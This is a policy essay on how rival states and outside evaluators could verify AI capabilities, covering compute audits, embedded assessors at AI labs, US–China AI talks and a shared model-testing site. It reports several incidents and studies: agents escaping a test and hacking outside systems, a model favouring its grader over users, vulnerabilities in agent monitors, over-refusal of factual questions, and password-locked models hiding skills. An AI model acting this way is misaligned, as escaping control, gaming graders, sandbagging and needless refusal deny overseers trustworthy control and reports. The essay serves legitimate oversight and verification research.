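Inspectors could in principle find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states might check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no large-scale computing had gone undeclared. The second task is as hard here as it was in nuclear inspection.

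The proposal has six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

One technique resembles a financial audit. The owner declares its large computing jobs, and inspectors repeat small parts of them on a separate computer that both sides trust. Then they check whether the declared jobs add up to what the site could have done. Horinger's running chips can do about 1.6 × 10²⁰ simple operations a second. In practice, AI jobs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum. At 40%, over 90 days (about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds), the site would do

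1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the owner declares jobs that total only 3 × 10²⁶. The missing 2 × 10²⁶ could be a secret training run, but the owner could reply that its engineers had achieved only 24% efficiency. To judge that answer, inspectors would need to know how good the engineers were. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem.

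This kind of inspection could reveal more than a warhead count does. Besides counting chips, it could confirm a declared model's test score, even for an unreleased model, while keeping the weights secret. But much of the technology does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are.

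*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because inspectors might otherwise see military secrets. Inspectors in Iraq had the same difficulty with Saddam Hussein's palaces.

### Testing a model from outside

Testers don't need a developer's consent to evaluate a model whose weights are public. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025 and more DeepSeek and Qwen models that June, without the companies' involvement. METR could run the real models, but the developers still chose which ones to publish and when.

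Companies that keep their weights secret have to arrange access for outside testers. OpenAI has given such testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the testers examined how well the model could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks, and whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight.

In the summer of 2025, two direct rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual tests, while OpenAI's own models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests,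 but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most respects.

These tests showed that competitors can find and publish each other's weaknesses without either company withdrawing. But the researchers tested the models separately, so the work was not fully joint, and they mostly studied how the models tended to behave rather than their maximum capabilities. Neither company learned what the other planned to release next. Also that summer, Anthropic stopped OpenAI's ordinary use of Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms against building competing products, but said it would still allow safety testing.

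An independent evaluator can see more than a competitor can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and other non-public information. The companies probably wouldn't have shown all this to each other. METR's role was close to that of the neutral inspector Coe and Vaynman proposed. The companies had a say in what METR could disclose, but METR said they had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

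### Assessors inside the companies

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. The dangers can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluation group, used these points in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to argue that evaluators need the same access as employees.

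The first trial took place in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is the clearest evidence that an outsider with inside access can find problems the host has missed.

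A second assessment was less complete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

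In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six METR staff, whom it compared to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

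OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other plans. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

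The fourth organisation, Transluce, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

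Transluce itself says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

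These limits matter a great deal for learning about skill, because failed runs often reveal it best, as they did with the sapphire crystals. Staff at an AI company are likely to discuss failures in messages and at their desks, and the OpenAI assessors will see little of that. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing."

Joint research can provide some of this contact. Before the pilot, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI had studied versions of o3 from several stages of one training run. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured what it believed its grader wanted over what it believed its users or OpenAI's leaders wanted. Customers never had access to the earlier versions, so outsiders could not have found this by testing the released model. The results concern the model's behaviour rather than OpenAI's know-how, but Apollo's researchers presumably learned something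 about how well OpenAI's teams worked.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more directly about capability, since it examines whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

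METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

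METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Satellite images could not have established this, and an analyst who watched only Anthropic's data centres would have missed a large part of the company's progress.

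But readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but officials who want to rely on the estimate still have to trust METR.

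Access did not remove METR's uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Unlike weapons designers, who usually know more about their products than any visitor can, AI developers are often still finding out what their systems can do.

Developers may also miss what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company discovered a fourth in August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. METR did not find the fourth case itself, but Anthropic might not have looked again if it had not been preparing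 to show its records to outsiders.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one it called "Model 2". Anthropic judged this model slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. The company published a redacted version of the report and gave METR a fuller one.

METR published its first review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling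 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The fuller version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is good evidence that confidential material can correct a favourable impression, but weak evidence for the value of working inside a company, because Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from. Anthropic engaged them before it announced the employee-like access, which they did not have. Anthropic also wrote the report and chose its examples, so the reviewers had no way to find any worse failure of its monitoring that it overlooked or left out.

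Anthropic could have vetoed the critical review but redacted nothing, which is to the company's credit in this case. Still, when a host can veto publication, readers may not know about any harsher reviews it blocked.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the 11-week assessment and was published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but it questioned an important part of Anthropic's case because it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning. Two reviews of one company's report can't show how often closer access would have this result elsewhere.

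### Why a rival state is a harder case

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, partly to persuade the public that they take safety seriously. They also want answers to many of the questions their assessors are investigating. If an assessor discovers that a model can escape its monitoring, the company can fix the problem. But a government that is hiding its best model from a rival gains nothing when the rival's scientists find it.

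Companies can also withdraw outside assessors' access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. The comparison with banks is weak on that last point, since the law gives American bank examiners their access. A Chinese assessor in San Francisco, or an American one in Beijing, would be much more independent of the host than METR is, but the host would trust that assessor much less.

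The host would have good reasons for that distrust, because redaction keeps information out of a published report but the assessor has already seen it. Anthropic can tolerate METR knowing things that would help a competitor because METR does not build frontier models. An assessor from a rival state would return to a country with companies that build them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off the premises, vetting them, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. They argue that on-site access can be safer than remote access, because the company can use physical security to protect its most sensitive systems. That security would help keep a rival from copying the weights, but it would do less to protect ideas that a visitor could remember, and an American court could hardly stop a scientist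 in Beijing from using them.

A rival state also has many developers. METR's six staff at Anthropic can tell the public something about Anthropic, but nothing about a secret project at another company or in a military laboratory. Assessors could spend months inside one Chinese company and still have to guess about the others, as Hecker did about North Korea's other enrichment plants. Combining methods would help a little, because a secret project would have less compute to use if inspectors could account for most of a country's large data centres.

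Some of the new terms might still work between rivals. Transluce, for example, has the right to publish a list of refused requests, which would reveal few of the host's secrets but give outsiders some idea of the limits the host set. Between states, though, even the request could be sensitive, because asking about a particular model can reveal that the visitor's government already knows about it.

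## Joint AI work between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither agreement provides for American and Chinese engineers to work on the same model. The two governments have begun talks, but joint work is still only a proposal.

### The dialogue in 2026

American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, before Presidents Trump and Xi discussed new ones at their Beijing summit two years later. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two presidents agreed to a new round. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the idea came up and was not formalised.

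US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beforehand, Bessent said he expected to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the AI talks (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state attackers (now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

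Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the formal agreement. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which also differ slightly on timing. The American version schedules the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese one "in November".

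It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and Trump for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese account of the meeting (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That account does not mention a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

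Bessent, however, said the day after the summit that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than President Biden's November 2024 agreement with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiong records only a more general call from Xi for AI to stay under human control. Neither account describes a way to check such a promise.

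Less is public about the incident channel. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What talks can reveal

In July, former US officials argued that talks with China would serve American security even if they produced nothing but dialogue. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going". She said she wanted to know how Chinese developers were working and where they were succeeding or failing. She also asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerability, "much less how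 to exploit it". Chinese officials who read those remarks would have good reason to disclose less in such talks.

Chu hoped to learn more than the current agenda is likely to provide. Officials who exchange testing methods can learn which dangers the other side tests for, and perhaps which it has overlooked, but they do not see a model fail or watch engineers try to fix it. They may not know much about these failures and fixes themselves, since companies build most frontier models in both countries. Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the planned alert system.

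An alert could reveal more than a meeting. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped from a test and attacked outside computers, Washington would learn that at least one Chinese model could do this. But each government decides what to report, so a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that its models lack such capabilities. Earlier direct lines between the two countries also have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

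Chinese officials describe the purpose of the talks differently. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should "jointly develop and govern" AI and discuss rules and standards for the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026)). The ministry had earlier rejected American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned against "spreading panic", Guancha reported.

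None of these statements describes the talks as a way to find out what American companies can do, though a government would be unlikely to say so publicly. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it would be based on shared vulnerabilities. He thought it could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Each side would need to know what had just happened, which is much less information than it would need to judge how capable the other's engineers are.

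### Which safety research would be safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines what work rivals could reasonably do together, using US–China cooperation as a case study. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

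The comparison covers four areas. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about AI, such as whether a data centre is running only the jobs its owner declared. Protocols are agreed procedures, including what to do when a model misbehaves. Infrastructure is the shared technical systems around models, such as a way to trace an AI agent to the person responsible for it. Evaluations test what models can do or tend to do.

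Bucknall and colleagues find verification mechanisms and shared protocols the most suitable areas for joint work. Researchers can develop a method for auditing computing jobs with ordinary chips and a small public model, without improving either country's best models. Both sides also have to trust the finished method, which is a reason to build it together, as American and Soviet scientists found in the Joint Verification Experiment. Protocols are even safer, because the partners can agree on who calls whom without showing each other any code.

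The other two areas involve more risk. If both countries relied on the same infrastructure, each would have to worry about hidden back doors. Evaluations of dangerous skills may require expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and a good test also gives a developer a target to train towards.

For a government that mainly wants to learn about its rival, the order of preference would be nearly the reverse. Bucknall and colleagues count the disclosure of sensitive information as a danger, but that information is often what such a government is looking for. The four areas would probably disclose the following:

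| Area | What a partner could learn | What it would probably not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | The other side's skill in chip security and cryptography, and perhaps how efficiently its data centres run | How good its best models are |
| Protocols | Which incidents it fears and how quickly its institutions can react | Almost anything about its technical skill |
| Infrastructure | The quality of its software and security engineering | How it trains its models |
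| Evaluations | How well the chosen models perform and how good its testers are | Anything about models that it leaves out |

Verification research might still help indirectly, by producing a method that both sides trust. Inspectors could later use that method to check data centres, and they might learn more about computing capacity than the researchers who designed it did.

### A joint laboratory

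In 2025 Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published a proposal for a joint US–China AI laboratory. How much the laboratory's researchers learned about each other would depend on whom each government sent and what it allowed them to do.

Suppose first that the laboratory studied only the safety of public models. The Americans would get to know their Chinese colleagues, including how they reacted when experiments failed. But the Chinese government would have chosen those colleagues. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A government that worries about short trips is unlikely to lend its best engineers for two years. American companies would presumably be just as reluctant to lend theirs.

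A joint laboratory that trained its own frontier model would reveal more. Both sides would know how that model worked, and each would have some chance of noticing if the other's engineers held back. For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days. If DeepSeek engineers at a joint laboratory needed 170 days on the same chips to train a model that was no better, they might be withholding some of their methods. The new team might also just be inexperienced, but that explanation would be less convincing if a second or third run were also slow.

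This comparison works only for methods the company has published. If DeepSeek had found a way to halve the computing it needed, its engineers could match the published figure and keep the better method secret. The joint laboratory would therefore reveal only what each side had assigned to it, which is a lower bound on what that side could do at home.

The two governments could try to solve this by making the laboratory the only place where anyone may train frontier models. Each side would then have a strong reason to send good people. But each would want proof that the other was not training models elsewhere, so they would still need inspectors.

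Even a small joint AI laboratory would need its own agreement, because the 2024 science agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, and the United States counts AI as one of them.

### Distillation and chip controls

American critics of such a laboratory could start with distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". In talks that July, however, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if China was denying wrongdoing rather than distillation.

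Distillation is a standard technique that companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is mostly about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

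An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the accusations are right, the companies did all this through ordinary online access, and keeping Chinese scientists out of a joint laboratory would not have stopped them. But distillation shows that a joint project could leak a model's abilities through its answers, even if nobody copied its weights. The accusations also make joint work harder to defend politically. The accused companies are among those whose skill US officials most want to judge, and a project with them could easily end the way work with Chinese nuclear scientists did around the time of the Cox Report.

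Chip controls are a more practical difficulty. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, AsiaOne reported. That week the US also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A joint laboratory in a third country might also need a licence.

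Washington would hesitate to grant one if a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, and there is some evidence that it is. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese researchers would also have reason to hide information, because a frank account of which chips they had used, and where, could show Washington how their employers were getting around its controls.

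Ideas are harder to control than chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company did not publish its training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests. OpenAI seems to have gained only months from its secrecy.

This weakens the case against joint work somewhat. If a Chinese team would discover an idea within four months anyway, the United States loses only those four months when an American gives it away. But models now improve so quickly that four months can matter a great deal.

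### What Chinese laboratories already publish

American researchers can learn a lot about Chinese AI without a joint laboratory. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their best models, often with long technical reports. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 even had a section on failed attempts. The team had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning separately and using a search method that explores many possible next steps, but neither worked well enough.

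Still, the reports leave out a good deal. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million but noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Readers cannot tell how many attempts came before the successful run, the number Collins wanted laboratories to report.

DeepSeek has also said little about its training data. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in the data for its base model contained many answers from OpenAI models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Readers have no good way to check this claim, but a colleague who had helped collect the data would know whether it was true.

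Researchers in the two countries also write papers together. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of US–China collaborations on AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. They were more common than collaborations between any other two countries, but grew by only about 2% in 2021. Will Knight's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (*Wired*, 2026) reported that 141 of the 5,290 papers (2.7%) at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from institutions in both countries in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024.

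These papers give Americans a fair idea of the talent available to Chinese companies. Americans learn much less from them about the companies' unreleased work, because a co-author at a Chinese university may know no more about DeepSeek's next model than an American does.

Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, came closer to lasting joint work. In 2015 four of its researchers, led by Kaiming He, introduced ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers around the world adopted it. Microsoft could see how good young Chinese researchers were because it employed them, but it could hardly employ them without also benefiting China. Wang Jian, who had helped run the laboratory, went on to found Alibaba's cloud computing business.

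### A shared site for testing models

A shared site where each country tested the other's models would be less ambitious than a joint laboratory and probably easier to control. Each country already tests the other's public models on its own. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed the risks of American and Chinese models. A shared site would be worth building only if it offered more than this, such as access to unreleased models or help from the people who built them.

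Allies have tried a simple version of joint testing. In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore announced the results of their test of Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that anyone could download. Rivals would need more safeguards, especially if they tested closed models.

Suppose the two governments set up a site in a third country and each nominates one model. The owners install their models on computers with no outside connection. Each owner provides a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. If anyone changes a file, the code no longer matches, so both teams can confirm that they are testing the same model throughout.

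Each team writes 200 tasks in programming, science and computer security. Both teams then test both models on all 400 tasks, using their own tools and instructions. The share of tasks solved might look like this:

| | Tested by the US team | Tested by the Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 70% | 55% |
| Chinese model | 50% | 60% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because engineers usually know how to get the best performance from their own model. With 400 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the Chinese team's ten-point lead on the Chinese model is unlikely to be due to chance. If the Americans had relied only on their own tests, they would have underestimated that model.

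The teams could then work together to find out why their scores differ. Perhaps the Chinese engineers told the model to check its answers and start again when it found a mistake. Once they showed the Americans how to do this, the American score for the Chinese model might rise to 60% too. The same demonstration would give the Americans both a better estimate of Chinese capabilities and a technique they could use on their own models.

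Overall, the two sides would stand to gain and lose roughly the following:

| | US side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | How well the Chinese model works in expert hands, how skilled the Chinese testers are and which dangers they look for | How far the Chinese model trails the American one on the same tasks, and how Americans search for dangerous skills |
| What stays hidden from it | The Chinese model's training data, computing costs and failed runs, and any better Chinese model | The same facts about American models, including any stronger ones that companies keep for internal use |
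| What it could lose | The American model's weights, answers that could help to train a rival, testing techniques and secret tasks | The same things, plus possible evidence of distillation |

The model's answers would be easy to leak. If each team let a model try each of the 400 tasks ten times, it would collect 4,000 answers. That is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation, but it could be enough to improve another model. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model and roughly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics competition. The site should therefore keep the answers and let the teams take home only scores and agreed summaries.

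The tasks would also need protection. A test of hacking skill might use a software flaw that only one government knows about, and a developer that had seen the tasks could train its next model to pass them. The partners could write new tasks for each round, but this would take time and make results harder to compare between rounds.

An owner that wanted its model to look weak would be harder to catch. The Chinese team could report 50%, and the two teams would agree on a figure that was too low. An owner could also tamper with the model before handing it over. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the user's instructions contained a password. A little extra training on good examples often brought the skill back. The visiting team could try the same training, but only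 if the owner let it modify a copy of the model.

The choice of models would limit the site most. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the files, but the owner may have a better model elsewhere. Embedded assessors at American companies see some models that the companies use only internally, whereas visitors to the shared site would see only what each government had agreed to send.

If the governments sent only models that were already on sale, they would gain better scores and some knowledge of each other's testers. They would learn more from unreleased models. A company might agree to send one a few weeks before its release, when there was little left to keep secret. Over several rounds, each side could compare the models at the site with what the same companies released soon afterwards. If a company repeatedly sent a mediocre model and then released a much better one a month later,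 the other side would know not to rely on what it sent.
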